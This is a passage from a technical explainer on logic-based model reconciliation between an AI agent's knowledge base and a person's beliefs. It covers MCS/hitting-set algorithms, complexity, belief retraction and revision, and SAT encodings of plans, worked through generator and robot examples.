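When the algorithm computes an MCS, the person's clauses have to be hard because the hitting sets are built from MCSes. A hard clause never appears in an MCS, so it never appears in a candidate or counts toward its size. The argument can therefore use the person's beliefs without making the update larger. The last call reverses the roles, making the update's clauses hard and the person's clauses soft, because the update is now fixed and the algorithm is finding which of the person's beliefs it depends on.

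### The example in full

For the person who believes ¬c and f, the hard clauses are ¬c, f and ¬a. The soft clauses are C1, C2, C4 and C5, without C3 because it is the same as the person's ¬c. The run that Vasileiou and colleagues report has three rounds.

In the first round, the list and the candidate are both empty. The clauses ¬c, f and ¬a are satisfiable together, so the person cannot yet conclude a. The solver then computes an MCS. It can keep C1 and C5 by making b true and d false, but then it can't keep C2, since c is false, or C4, since d is false. The first MCS is { C2, C4 }, so every successful update contains C2 or C4.

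In the second round, { C2 } and { C4 } are both smallest hitting sets, and the algorithm takes { C2 }. The person would now know that b leads to c and could rule out b, but could not conclude a without knowing that one of a and b has to be true. If a, b, c and d are all false, C2, C4 and C5 are true and only C1 is false, so the second MCS is { C1 }. When an MCS has a single clause, every update must include that clause.

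In the third round, the algorithm must include C1 and either C2 or C4. It tries { C1, C2 }. Given ¬a, C1 requires b, and C2 then requires c. This contradicts the person's belief ¬c, so the update is sufficient.

The last solver call keeps C1, C2 and ¬a hard and makes ¬c and f soft. The contradiction needs ¬c but not f, so the algorithm returns { C1, C2, ¬c }. The update is { C1, C2 }, because the person already knows that c is false. The agent therefore tells the person that a or b is true and that b implies c.

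This run didn't need the third MCS, { C2, C5 }. The algorithm would have found it by trying { C1, C4 } in the third round. The person would then know that b leads to d, but not that d is false, so a still wouldn't follow. When b and d are true, C2 and C5 are the only false clauses. Once { C2, C5 } is on the list, { C1, C2 } is the only hitting set with two clauses, so the algorithm has to choose it.

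The person's knowledge of ¬c breaks the tie between the two supports. KB_a alone has five MCSes: { C1 }, { C2, C4 }, { C2, C5 }, { C3, C4 } and { C3, C5 }. Making C3 hard removes the last two. Of the remaining three, C1 hits the first, and the other two can be hit either by C2 alone or by C4 and C5 together. The smallest update is therefore { C1, C2 }, which has two clauses, while the alternative, { C1, C4, C5 }, has three. If the person had known ¬d instead of ¬c, the smallest update would have been { C1, C4 }.

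The algorithm minimises only the update. For the person's own beliefs, the last call returns a set from which nothing can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest such set. If either two of the person's beliefs or a different ten would complete the argument, the algorithm may return the ten. This matters only if the agent spells out the whole argument, or if the person has to work out which old beliefs to combine with the new ones.

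For the variant of their definition that takes every premise from KB_a, Vasileiou and colleagues replace KB_h in steps 5, 6 and 7 with the clauses the agent and the person share. In the example, this removes only f. For the receptionist, it removes the belief about Tuesdays, so "it is Tuesday" fails the test.

### Why the loop ends with a smallest update

When a candidate fails, the new MCS by construction contains none of the candidate's clauses. The candidate contains a clause from every MCS already on the list, so each failure adds a new MCS to the list. A finite set of clauses has only finitely many subsets, so the failures must end, at the latest when the list contains every MCS. By the duality, a candidate that hits every MCS contradicts KB_h and ¬φ, so φ follows.

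When a candidate first passes the test, no smaller update exists. To see why, let U be any set of the agent's clauses that would work as an update. U must hit every MCS. If it missed one, it would lie within the clauses left after removing that MCS, which are consistent with KB_h and ¬φ, so φ would not follow. U therefore hits every MCS on the current list. Since the candidate is a smallest set that does this, U has at least as many clauses as the candidate.

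The argument doesn't require a complete list of MCSes. In the example, { C2, C4 } and { C1 } have no clause in common, so any update needs at least two clauses, and { C1, C2 } has exactly two. Liffiton and Sakallah describe *CAMUS*, an earlier program for listing all MUSes, which computes every MCS before any hitting sets. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) describes another earlier algorithm, DAA, which alternates between computing MCSes and hitting sets, as the reconciliation algorithm does. But DAA uses minimal hitting sets rather than smallest ones, so the first MUS it finds may be large.

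The candidates never get smaller between rounds, because each new MCS adds a requirement. If someone stops the program early, the size of the last candidate is therefore a lower bound on the size of any explanation. But the person gets no explanation, because every candidate so far has failed. An agent with a deadline would need a fallback, such as a support that is only subset-minimal. Vasileiou and colleagues mention approximate solutions as future work.

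The proof doesn't depend on propositional logic. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that the algorithm works for any kind of constraint, as long as a program can decide whether a set of such constraints is satisfiable. *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, by Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues, builds on the same hitting-set approach for a richer logic whose formulas can include "for every" and "there is".

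### How hard the problem is

Finding a subset-minimal support by removing clauses one at a time takes about one solver call per clause. Finding a smallest support is much harder in theory. Vasileiou and colleagues state that deciding whether a support with at most k clauses exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains yes-or-no problems of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here X is a set of at most k clauses, Y is an assignment of truth values, and the condition is that Y makes φ true or makes a clause in X false. Satisfiability has only the "is there" part, since an assignment is easy to check. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in the class.

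Marques-Silva and Mencía credit the corresponding result for MUSes to Liberatore (2005). It carries over to supports. Suppose we add the same new proposition z to every clause in a contradictory set, so that each clause C becomes C ∨ z. The new set is consistent, because z can be true, and it entails z, because the original clauses can't all be true. Each support for z corresponds to an MUS of the same size in the original set, so a fast method for finding smallest supports would also find smallest MUSes quickly. Adding a listener can't make the problem easier in the worst case, because the listener may know nothing.

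The 2020 paper places the problem of computing a smallest support in the class FP with a Σ₁ᵖ oracle, which would mean that a fast program could solve it with a moderate number of calls to a perfect SAT solver. Σ₁ᵖ is almost certainly a misprint for Σ₂ᵖ. A program that has a smallest support can count its clauses to decide whether a support with at most k clauses exists, and that decision problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If a moderate number of SAT calls could solve it, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would collapse. Marques-Silva and Mencía instead give a logarithmic number of calls to a Σ₂ᵖ oracle, an imagined program that answers any question in that class in one step. The number is logarithmic because each call halves the range of possible sizes, so about ten calls are enough for 1,000 clauses.

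The reconciliation algorithm uses only SAT calls for its logical tests, but it may need exponentially many, depending on the structure of the knowledge. In the earlier example, the conclusion is ten steps from a known fact, with two ways of making each step and two clauses for each way. There are 1,024 supports but only 41 MCSes: the starting fact by itself and, for each step, four pairs that take one clause from each way, because a repair has to block both ways of making the step. The loop therefore ends after at most 41 failures. By contrast, ten separate supports of four clauses each have 4¹⁰ MCSes, more than a million. The loop may stop long before finding them all, but it is not guaranteed to.

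Some evidence suggests that many easy calls are better than a few hard ones. In *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016) tested hitting-set algorithms on a closely related problem. A version that replaced the SAT solver with a solver for the harder class solved none of their test problems, and they suspect that each call was too hard.

Starting with a good list of MCSes can also help. If several MCSes have no clauses in common, every MUS must contain a different clause from each, so it has at least as many clauses as there are MCSes in that group. In their 2015 experiments on smallest MUSes, Ignatiev, Janota and Marques-Silva computed such MCSes in advance. Their main solver then solved 444 of 682 test problems within the time limit, compared with 325 without this step. The gain may not be the same for model reconciliation, because that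 solver used a different search method. Vasileiou and colleagues left optimisations of this kind for later work.

### Weighted updates and abduction

If clauses have different weights, the algorithm looks for a hitting set with the lowest total weight instead of one with the fewest clauses. The rest of the loop and the proof stay the same, except that the proof compares total weights instead of numbers of clauses. The weights should be positive, since otherwise a candidate could include useless clauses without increasing its total weight.

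Suppose C2 is hard to understand and has a weight of 4, while C1, C4 and C5 each have a weight of 1. Once the list contains { C2, C4 } and { C1 }, the candidate with the lowest total weight is { C1, C4 }, at 2. It fails, which adds { C2, C5 } to the list. The candidate { C1, C2 } has a total weight of 5, so the algorithm tries { C1, C4, C5 }, which has a total weight of 3 and passes. The algorithm returns this longer explanation, which doesn't use the person's knowledge of ¬c.

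Gamba and colleagues use a weighted loop of this kind to explain logic puzzles step by step, and they also restrict which hitting sets the program may choose. At each step, their method selects one of the remaining facts to explain. Previously, they ran a separate search for each fact and kept the result with the lowest total weight. They now run a single search in which the hitting set must contain exactly one negated fact. For n facts, this reduces the number of searches over the whole puzzle from the order of n² to the order of n.

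Restrictions could be useful in model reconciliation too. If KB_a contains the conclusion φ as a clause, leaving φ out of the soft clauses prevents the agent from giving φ as its own explanation. This works as long as the rest of KB_a, together with KB_h, still entails φ. If it doesn't, the solver can keep every soft clause in the first round, and the MCS is empty. No update can hit an empty set, so the agent has no other explanation.

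The 2016 work on abduction by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva uses nearly the same loop to find the hypotheses with the lowest total weight that make an observation follow from a background theory. Model reconciliation is almost the same problem, with KB_h as the theory, the agent's new clauses as the hypotheses and φ as the observation. In abduction, however, the hypotheses may contradict the theory, so the program must also check that each successful candidate is consistent with the theory, and look for another if it isn't. The reconciliation algorithm removes conflicts before the loop begins, so it needs only one test per candidate.

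This difference also changes what is hard to compute. In abduction, deciding whether any explanation exists is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In model reconciliation, an explanation always exists, because the agent can tell the person everything it knows, and the hard part is finding the shortest one. The drawback of removing conflicts in advance is that the algorithm chooses which of the person's beliefs to discard before it has determined which clauses the explanation will use.

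## What happens when the human's beliefs contradict the agent's?

If an agent could only add clauses to a person's knowledge base, any clause that contradicts one of the person's beliefs would count as a complete explanation of every conclusion, because a contradictory knowledge base passes the unsatisfiability test for all of them. Such an explanation would be only one clause long, so few others would be shorter.

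Vasileiou and colleagues give this example in their 2025 paper:

KB_a = { a, ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ c }, KB_h = { ¬a, ¬a ∨ b } and φ = b.

The person knows the rule "if a, then b" but believes that a is false. The explanation is the pair ⟨{a}, {¬a}⟩, which adds a and retracts ¬a. The person then believes {a, ¬a ∨ b}, which entails b.

Now suppose the agent has to explain c instead, and the person doesn't know the rule ¬a ∨ c. If the agent adds a and retracts nothing, the result is { ¬a, ¬a ∨ b, a }, which is contradictory and therefore entails c. The agent would stop there, although the person has no belief connecting a with c. Retracting ¬a leaves { a, ¬a ∨ b }, which does not entail c. The correct explanation therefore retracts ¬a and adds both a and ¬a ∨ c.

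### Removing conflicts before the search

The 2020 algorithm of Vasileiou and colleagues resolves conflicts before it searches for an update. It treats the agent's clauses as hard and the person's other clauses as soft, then deletes a minimal correction set (MCS) of the soft clauses from KB_h. In the example above, it deletes ¬a, which is soft and contradicts the hard clause a.

The published pseudocode is ambiguous here. A superscript h marks clauses as hard, so KB_a with that superscript should mean that all of KB_a is hard. But a few lines earlier, the same symbol stands for the clauses that the two parties share. On that reading, the hard and soft clauses together are just KB_h, which the paper assumes is consistent, so there would be nothing to remove. The step therefore has an effect only if all of KB_a is hard.

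The 2025 version repeats the ambiguous symbol, but its worked example supports the same reading. The agent has the five clauses from the earlier example (a ∨ b, ¬b ∨ c, ¬c, ¬b ∨ d, ¬d), and the person believes b and ¬c. These two beliefs are compatible with each other, yet the algorithm removes b. Removing b makes sense only if the algorithm compares it with the whole of KB_a, which entails ¬b.

Comparing everything with everything has a cost. Take

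KB_a = { p, p→q, r }, KB_h = { p, ¬r } and φ = q.

The person only needs to learn p→q, since adding it gives { p, ¬r, p→q }, which is consistent and entails q. But the preprocessing step also removes ¬r because it conflicts with r. If q is about a robot's route and r is about what the canteen is serving, the person has to give up an unrelated belief about the canteen's food to understand the route.

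The 2020 algorithm also returns only the support, not the clauses it deleted from KB_h, so the agent has no list of retractions to pass on. The person still believes ¬r, but the agent's copy of their beliefs no longer contains it. This doesn't affect q, but it could matter if the agent used the same copy in a later conversation.

The step does, however, prevent the agent from building an explanation on a belief it considers false. Suppose the person believes ¬r and the rule "if p and not r, then q", but doesn't know p. Telling them p would make q follow, but only because they are wrong about r. Once ¬r is removed, the agent has to supply both p and p→q, an argument it considers sound.

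### Retracting only what the explanation requires

The 2022 definition by Vasileiou and colleagues is much looser about retractions, letting the person give up any set of clauses outside the explanation as long as the result is consistent. They say this set should intuitively be small, but choose not to require it. Since their definition also requires the explanation to entail φ by itself, a person who forgot everything else would technically satisfy it.

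The 2022 definition at least allows the person to keep ¬r and to keep disagreeing with the agent about which block is on top of which, as in the earlier example. The 2020 preprocessing step would remove that disagreement before the search began, regardless of what the agent wanted to explain. But without preprocessing, the 2022 search algorithm would accept p alone in the case where the person reaches q through a false belief about r.

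The 2025 algorithm avoids both problems:

1. Set aside a minimal set of the person's clauses that conflict with KB_a.
2. Look for a smallest addition that makes φ follow from what is left.
3. Put back as many of the clauses from step 1 as possible without causing a contradiction. The ones that cannot go back are the retractions.

In the canteen example, the algorithm sets ¬r aside, finds p→q, and then puts ¬r back, so the person has nothing to retract. In the example with five clauses, it sets b aside and adds a ∨ b and ¬b ∨ c. It can't put b back, because b and ¬b ∨ c together imply c, which contradicts the person's belief ¬c. The agent therefore reports two additions and one retraction.

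This procedure minimises additions and retractions one after the other, not together. Suppose a supervisor knows that the robot takes corridor B if a manager orders it to, or if there is a crate in corridor A that is too heavy to push. Both are true. The agent can say "a manager ordered it", which is one clause. But the supervisor has three grounds for thinking that nobody gave an order: the managers are away, the order log is empty, and the radio is down. Each has its own rule, such as "if the log is empty, nobody gave an order". To accept that a manager gave the order, the supervisor has to give up at least one belief for each ground. The agent can instead say that there is a crate and that it is too heavy, which is two clauses but contradicts none of the supervisor's beliefs.

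The algorithm chooses the order, which requires one addition and three retractions, over an explanation that requires two additions and no retractions. This seems like the wrong priority, because giving up a belief that one has reasons for is probably harder than learning a new fact. To be understood, an agent should give a slightly longer explanation if that avoids an argument. The cost functions C₁, C₂ and C₃ would not correct the algorithm's choice, because they count only the clauses in the explanation.

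### The theory of belief revision

Logicians had a theory of how to absorb information that contradicts existing beliefs long before model reconciliation. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) distinguishes three operations. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

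AGM sets out postulates that any rational change of belief should satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic ones for revision. Three of them matter most here:

- Success: the new belief is part of the result.
- Vacuity: if the new belief contradicts nothing, revision just adds it, along with its consequences.
- Consistency: the result is consistent if the new belief is.

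The standard way to revise by p is to contract by ¬p and then add p, a recipe known as the Levi identity. For Omar, who believes the maintenance work is over, this means giving up "there is no work" and then accepting "there is work".

Vasileiou and colleagues argue that belief revision doesn't capture model reconciliation because it concerns one agent and its own beliefs, whereas reconciliation involves two knowledge bases. AGM also requires the agent to keep as many of its old beliefs as possible, but reconciliation minimises the explanation and doesn't require the person to keep anything.

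Both points are true of the definitions, but they overstate the difference between reconciliation and belief revision. Once the agent has chosen an explanation, only the person's knowledge base changes, which is a belief revision problem. The algorithms also preserve old beliefs in practice, because an MCS contains no unnecessary removals. I think the difference is that reconciliation has to choose the new information, which belief revision takes as given.

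A more awkward difference is that AGM describes a person by a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of what they believe. Omar believes ¬w, "there is no work", and the rule ¬w ∨ p, "if there is work, corridor A is impassable". But ¬w also entails ¬w ∨ ¬p, "if there is work, corridor A is passable", so his belief set contains both rules. When he learns that there is work, the rules lead to opposite conclusions about the corridor, and nothing in the set shows which rule he held independently of ¬w. To keep the right one, AGM needs an additional preference among beliefs.

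Belief bases avoid this because they list only the beliefs that someone holds in their own right, so derived beliefs disappear when the beliefs supporting them are removed. Omar's base contains ¬w ∨ p but not ¬w ∨ ¬p. KB_h is a belief base, so model reconciliation most closely resembles belief base revision.

Kernel contraction is a standard way to remove p from a belief base. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies p, which model reconciliation calls a support for p. To stop the base from implying p, one removes at least one belief from every kernel, so the removed beliefs form a hitting set. The 2025 algorithm's retractions fit this pattern, since each minimal set of the person's beliefs that rules out the addition is a kernel, and the MCS contains at least one belief from each.

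Belief revision also offers a theory of which beliefs to give up when there is a choice, which the reconciliation algorithms lack. Suppose Omar believes that the work finished yesterday, and that if it finished, there is no work now. When he learns that there is work, he can drop either belief. If the agent has no view on either, each is an acceptable MCS, and the solver returns whichever it finds first. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", or how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched. General laws usually rank above single facts, so Omar would keep the rule and conclude that the work didn't finish. Weights on the soft clauses could represent such a ranking. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) examines in user studies whether people revise their beliefs this way.

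### A generator that starts

Vasileiou and colleagues compare their method with related methods on two small problems about a generator. In the simpler one, a switch starts the generator and requires a full tank. The person knows that the tank was full, that the generator was off and is now running, and that the switch requires a full tank, but not that the switch starts the generator. The agent's explanation consists of two rules: using the switch makes the generator run, and if the generator goes from off to running, somebody used the switch.

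Neither rule contradicts the person's beliefs, so by Vacuity, AGM revision simply adds both. Reconciliation does the same, and the person can conclude that somebody used the switch.

Belief update gives a different result from belief revision. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished the two in 1991. Revision corrects a description of a world that has stayed the same, while update records that the world has changed. Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two propositions of which exactly one is true, which we can think of as two lamps with exactly one on. In revision, you learn that the left lamp is the one that is on, so you can conclude that the right one is off. In update, you learn that somebody has just made sure that the left lamp is on, so the right one may be on as well.

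An update takes each situation that the person considers possible and changes it as little as possible to fit the new information. The generator problem has two such situations, one in which somebody used the switch and one in which nobody did. The first already fits the new rules. The second can be made to fit in three equally small ways: somebody used the switch after all, the generator was already running at the start, or it is not running at the end. After the update, the person is no longer sure that the generator was off before or that it is running now, and cannot conclude that anybody used the switch. Vasileiou and colleagues reject update because the result violates the rules for how actions work. A simpler objection is that nothing in the world has changed, since the person was just missing some rules.

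They also say that abduction cannot solve this problem, because KB_h contains no causal rules from which to work back to a cause. This is true if hypotheses must be simple facts, as abduction usually requires, because simple facts cannot supply the missing rules. But the definition they give also allows rules as hypotheses, and the agent's two rules satisfy that definition.

### Can AGM revision start from a contradiction?

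The harder generator problem adds an auxiliary switch, which requires a half-full tank. The person again doesn't know that the main switch starts the generator, and this time thinks only the auxiliary switch can. They also know that the tank was not half full and that the generator started. These beliefs contradict each other before the agent says anything.

Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) handle this by replacing the person's mistaken formulas with the agent's. They assume that every mistaken formula in KB_h has a counterpart in KB_a that describes the same action or fact. To find the mistakes, their method works out what is true when the plan is carried out and checks which of the person's formulas are false. Here, "if the generator started, somebody used the auxiliary switch" becomes "if the generator started, somebody used one of the two switches". They call the method an approximation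 because it may also replace formulas that don't affect the conclusion.

They claim that abduction, update and AGM revision cannot be applied to this problem because KB_h is inconsistent. This is correct for abduction, because its definition requires a consistent result and adding formulas never removes a contradiction. It is also correct for update, because an inconsistent KB_h describes no possible situations to start from.

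For AGM revision, the claim is wrong as stated. The Consistency postulate requires a consistent result whenever the new information is consistent, whatever the old beliefs were. An AGM operator therefore has to return a consistent belief set here too, but it cannot make sensible use of what the person believed. A contradiction entails everything, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, and it contains every sentence in the language. Two people have the same belief set even if one is confused about a generator and the other about a corridor. The basic postulates allow any consistent belief set that contains the explanation, even one in which the tank was empty.

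Belief bases don't have this problem, because there are many different inconsistent bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called consolidation, which Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1991 and which makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing its more dispensable members. In the generator problem, the contradiction has a single kernel of five beliefs:

- the generator was off at the start;
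- it was running at the end;
- if it started, somebody used the auxiliary switch;
- the auxiliary switch requires a half-full tank;
- the tank was not half full.

Removing any one of these clauses restores consistency. The agent shares all of them except the third, so if we treat the agent's clauses as hard constraints, only the third can be removed. Adding the agent's two rules then gives exactly the knowledge base that Vasileiou and colleagues obtain by replacement. Their example shows that closed belief sets are the wrong representation for a confused person, but it doesn't show that belief revision in general fails. A theory of base revision needs a preference over which clauses to remove, and KB_a provides one here.

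### Diagnosis

Reiter's form of diagnosis starts from a model of a device in which every component is assumed to work. If observations contradict the model, a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain them. For example, if a torch doesn't light, one possible diagnosis is the bulb and another is the battery.

Declaring the bulb faulty withdraws the assumption that it works, although Vasileiou and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from model reconciliation on the grounds that diagnosis never requires removing knowledge. If we treat each of the person's clauses as a component that may be faulty, the minimal diagnoses are the possible minimal retractions. Diagnosis has no way to choose new information for the person, a task that resembles abduction. Model reconciliation needs both retraction and new information, and what the person has to give up depends on what the agent decides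 to say.

### Leaving the retraction to the listener

In all of the versions above, the agent works out which beliefs the person should give up. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, leave this to the listener. In their account, each listener has an epistemic state, which determines what they believe, and a revision operator, which determines how that state changes when they learn something. A statement α explains β to listener i if

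[α]ᵢ (Bᵢ β ∧ ¬Bᵢ ⊥)

or in words: after i revises their beliefs by α, i believes β and does not believe a contradiction (⊥).

One example involves three housemates and a wet floor. Bob knows that there is a hole in the roof, but he slept through the rain and believes that it did not rain. Tom saw the rain but believes that there is no hole. Mary, who knows both facts, tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole. Ordinary abduction would rule out both explanations because each contradicts what the listener believes.

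Bob also believes that the floor is dry. When he learns about the rain, he can conclude that the floor is wet, or he can go on believing that it is dry and decide that the handyman must have fixed the hole already. Both reactions are consistent, and the AGM postulates alone don't determine which one he will have. Shvo and colleagues assume that the housemates' revision operators "behave in a sensible way". In model reconciliation, Mary's knowledge base determines which belief Bob should give up. She knows that the hole is still there and that the floor is wet, so he should give up the belief that the floor is dry. Mary can offer him that correction, but he may not accept it. If he would decide that the hole had been fixed, "it rained" is a bad explanation for him, and Mary should also tell him that the handyman hasn't come yet.

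Vasileiou and colleagues consider the main difference between the two frameworks to be that theirs stores knowledge as logical formulas. In the rival framework, an epistemic state can take any form, including a neural network or a human brain. For contradictions, the rival framework's revision operator seems to me the more important difference, because it doesn't have to obey the AGM postulates. It could represent a listener who accepts new information only if they value it more than the beliefs it contradicts, or one who has core beliefs that no new information can change. Belief revision theorists have models of both. Model reconciliation always gives priority to the agent, even though the person may be right.

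Shvo and colleagues can also describe people who don't notice their own contradictions. Such a person might believe p and believe ¬p without combining the two, and so not believe p ∧ ¬p. A weaker kind of explanation only has to stop the listener from ruling out β. That might be enough to make Bob go and look at the floor.

The definition allows false explanations. For example, Mary could tell Bob that Tom poured water all over the floor, and if Bob believed her, this would count as an explanation. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as one of several criteria for preferring some explanations to others, whereas model reconciliation requires it, since every addition comes from KB_a.

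Shvo and colleagues give no algorithm, but suggest that one could extend existing abduction programs to handle the simplest cases. An agent that used their full account would need to estimate both what each person believes now and how that person changes their mind. The logical version needs only an estimate of current beliefs, but it has to assume that people will retract whatever the solver selects.

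## How does the method explain a plan?

People who question a plan may doubt that it works or think a shorter one exists. Logic-based model reconciliation uses a different test for each doubt, and an explanation that passes one test can fail the other.

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The initial state lists the facts that are true at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions are true when the agent reaches that action and the goal is true at the end, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less. When all actions cost the same, an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions.

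In human-aware planning, the agent evaluates a plan in its own model of the problem and in its estimate of the person's model. Its best plan may look wasteful or impossible in the person's model. The agent can then either switch to an "explicable" plan, which works in its own model and is close to optimal in the person's, or keep its plan and explain it.

### The original planning version

Chakraborti and colleagues define a model reconciliation problem as ⟨π*, ⟨Mᴿ, Mᴴ⟩⟩, where Mᴿ is the robot's model, Mᴴ is the robot's estimate of the person's model, and π* is a plan that is optimal in Mᴿ. They break each model into features, such as "driving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". An explanation is a set of changes to Mᴴ, each adding a feature that Mᴿ has or removing one that Mᴿ lacks.

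An explanation is complete if π* is optimal in the corrected model. It is monotonic if it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. Chakraborti and colleagues compare four types:

| Type | What the person learns | Complete | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | every difference about the actions in the plan | not always | not always |
| Model patch | every difference between the models | yes | yes |
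| Minimally complete explanation | a smallest set of changes that is complete | yes | not always |
| Minimally monotonic explanation | a smallest set of changes that is complete and monotonic | yes | yes |

The two patches need no search, but a model patch can be very long. A plan patch can include irrelevant details and still fail to correct a mistake about another action that makes a rival plan look better. Finding either kind of minimal explanation requires searching possible corrected models.

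The Fetch robot's four-step plan (pick up the block, tuck, drive, put the block down) shows how the minimal types differ. In the full example, the person is unaware of three things. Driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person does know that a separate action, crouching, lowers the torso. There are eight combinations of facts that the person could learn:

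| The person learns that | Shortest plan in the person's model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 3 steps, no tucking | no, too long |
| driving requires a tucked arm | 4 steps | yes |
| driving requires a lowered torso | 4 steps, with crouching | no, invalid |
| tucking lowers the torso | 3 steps, no tucking | no, too long |
| driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 steps, with tucking and crouching | no, invalid |
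| driving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | yes |
| driving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | yes |
| all three | 4 steps | yes |

The minimally complete explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the robot's plan no longer makes sense to them, because they think the robot has to crouch as well.

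To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues give a minimally monotonic explanation with two changes: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it. The table contains another explanation of the same size, in which driving requires tucked arms and tucking lowers the torso. This one seems better because, after the published explanation, the person can see that crouching would do just as well as tucking and may wonder why the robot tucks. The robot's plan still counts as optimal, since a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

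### Turning a plan into clauses

To use a SAT solver, Vasileiou and colleagues translate the planning problem into clauses with a technique that Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced in 1992. The technique requires a fixed plan length n. Each action gets one proposition for every step from 0 to n − 1, and each fact gets one for every step from 0 to n.

Their main example is the generator that a person doesn't know how to switch off. Switching it on requires a full tank, makes the generator run and leaves the tank no longer full. Switching it off requires a running generator and makes it true that the generator "has run", which is the goal. The optimal plan is to switch it on at step 0 and off at step 1. The translation has six parts:

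| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | what is true and false at the start | full₀, ¬running₀, ¬ran₀ |
| Goal | what must be true at the end | ran₂ |
| Preconditions | an action requires certain facts | off₀ → running₀ |
| Effects | an action changes certain facts | on₀ → running₁ |
| Frame axioms | a fact changes only if some action changes it | ¬ran₀ ∧ ran₁ → off₀ |
| Exclusion | two actions never happen at once | ¬on₀ ∨ ¬off₀ |

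Without frame axioms, the solver could make the goal true by letting facts change without an action causing them to. The exclusion clauses allow a step with no action, so a shorter plan would appear as one in which the goal is already true before step 2.

Even this small problem has 13 propositions, and the agent's knowledge base has 22 clauses. The person's knowledge base has 14 of those clauses, all except the eight about switching off.

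### Validity and optimality

A plan is valid in a knowledge base if the knowledge base, the plan's actions and the goal are all true in at least one situation. This is a satisfiability question. Vasileiou and colleagues call it credulous entailment, to distinguish it from ordinary entailment, which they call skeptical.

A plan of length n is optimal if it is valid and the knowledge base also entails that the goal is not reached at any earlier step:

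φ = ¬g₀ ∧ ¬g₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬gₙ₋₁

where gₜ means that the goal is true at step t. For the generator, φ is ¬ran₀ ∧ ¬ran₁. This definition measures a plan by its length, so it applies only when all actions cost the same.

The person's knowledge base includes ¬ran₀ but does not entail ¬ran₁, since nothing in it prevents the generator from "having run" by step 1. Vasileiou and colleagues give all eight missing clauses as the explanation. For optimality, two of them are enough:

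- off₀ → running₀
- ¬ran₀ ∧ ran₁ → off₀

If ran₁ were true, the frame axiom would require somebody to have switched the generator off at step 0, and the precondition would require it to have been running then. But the person knows that it wasn't running at the start, so ran₁ is false. The argument needs both clauses, because without the precondition somebody could switch off a generator that isn't running, and without the frame axiom ran₁ could become true by itself.

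Both clauses are about step 0 only, while the planning version corrects an action for all steps at once. In their 2020 work on hitting sets, Vasileiou and colleagues count it as an advantage that an explanation can isolate why a fact or an action was true at a particular step. But a person would probably rather hear the general rules, that switching off requires a running generator and that a run is complete only once somebody switches the generator off.

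The paper also states, wrongly by its own definition, that the plan is invalid for this person. The person's 14 clauses all come from the agent's 22, so the situation in which the agent's plan works also makes those 14 true. Even doing nothing for two steps is a valid plan for this person, because none of the 14 clauses stops ran₂ from becoming true without an action.

A plan is invalid in KB_h only if the person believes something false. The definition doesn't treat actions the person has never heard of as impossible, although doing so would make the paper's claim true.

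A false belief can enter KB_h if we translate the person's own description of the problem instead of deleting clauses from the agent's knowledge base. If that description omits switching off, no action makes "has run" true. The frame axiom then becomes ran₀ ∨ ¬ran₁ for step 0 and ran₁ ∨ ¬ran₂ for step 1, which means that a generator that has not yet run never will. Together with ¬ran₀, these clauses contradict the goal ran₂, so no plan is valid. The same missing knowledge can therefore leave a gap in KB_h or add a false clause, depending on how the designer builds KB_h.

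Vasileiou and colleagues compared their method with belief revision on two problems. The first has a gap in KB_h, and the second has a false frame axiom.

When the person has a false clause, a very small explanation can pass the validity test. Retracting ran₁ ∨ ¬ran₂ alone makes the generator plan valid again, even though the person still knows nothing about switching off. An algorithm that counts only additions could therefore return an empty update. The 2022 method of replacing false formulas with the agent's versions works better here, because the person also learns that switching off completes the run.

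A stricter test would leave the goal out of KB_h and check whether the plan's actions and the remaining clauses entail the goal. The person would then need the clause off₁ → ran₂, which means that switching off at step 1 achieves the goal. This is probably the most useful of the eight clauses for somebody who doubts that the plan works, but neither published test requires it.

### What later learning can undo

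Adding a clause to a knowledge base can only rule out situations that the knowledge base allowed before. If φ was true in all of those situations, it is still true in the ones that remain. So once the person can conclude that no shorter plan exists, learning more true clauses can't undo this conclusion, as long as the person keeps the clauses that support it.

A plan is valid only if at least one suitable situation remains, and a new clause may remove the last one. In the Fetch example, the robot tucks its arm at step 1 and drives at step 2, and the person has a frame axiom that only crouching lowers the torso. The person then learns the true clause "driving at step 2 requires a lowered torso at step 2". Since the robot never crouches, no remaining situation allows the plan.

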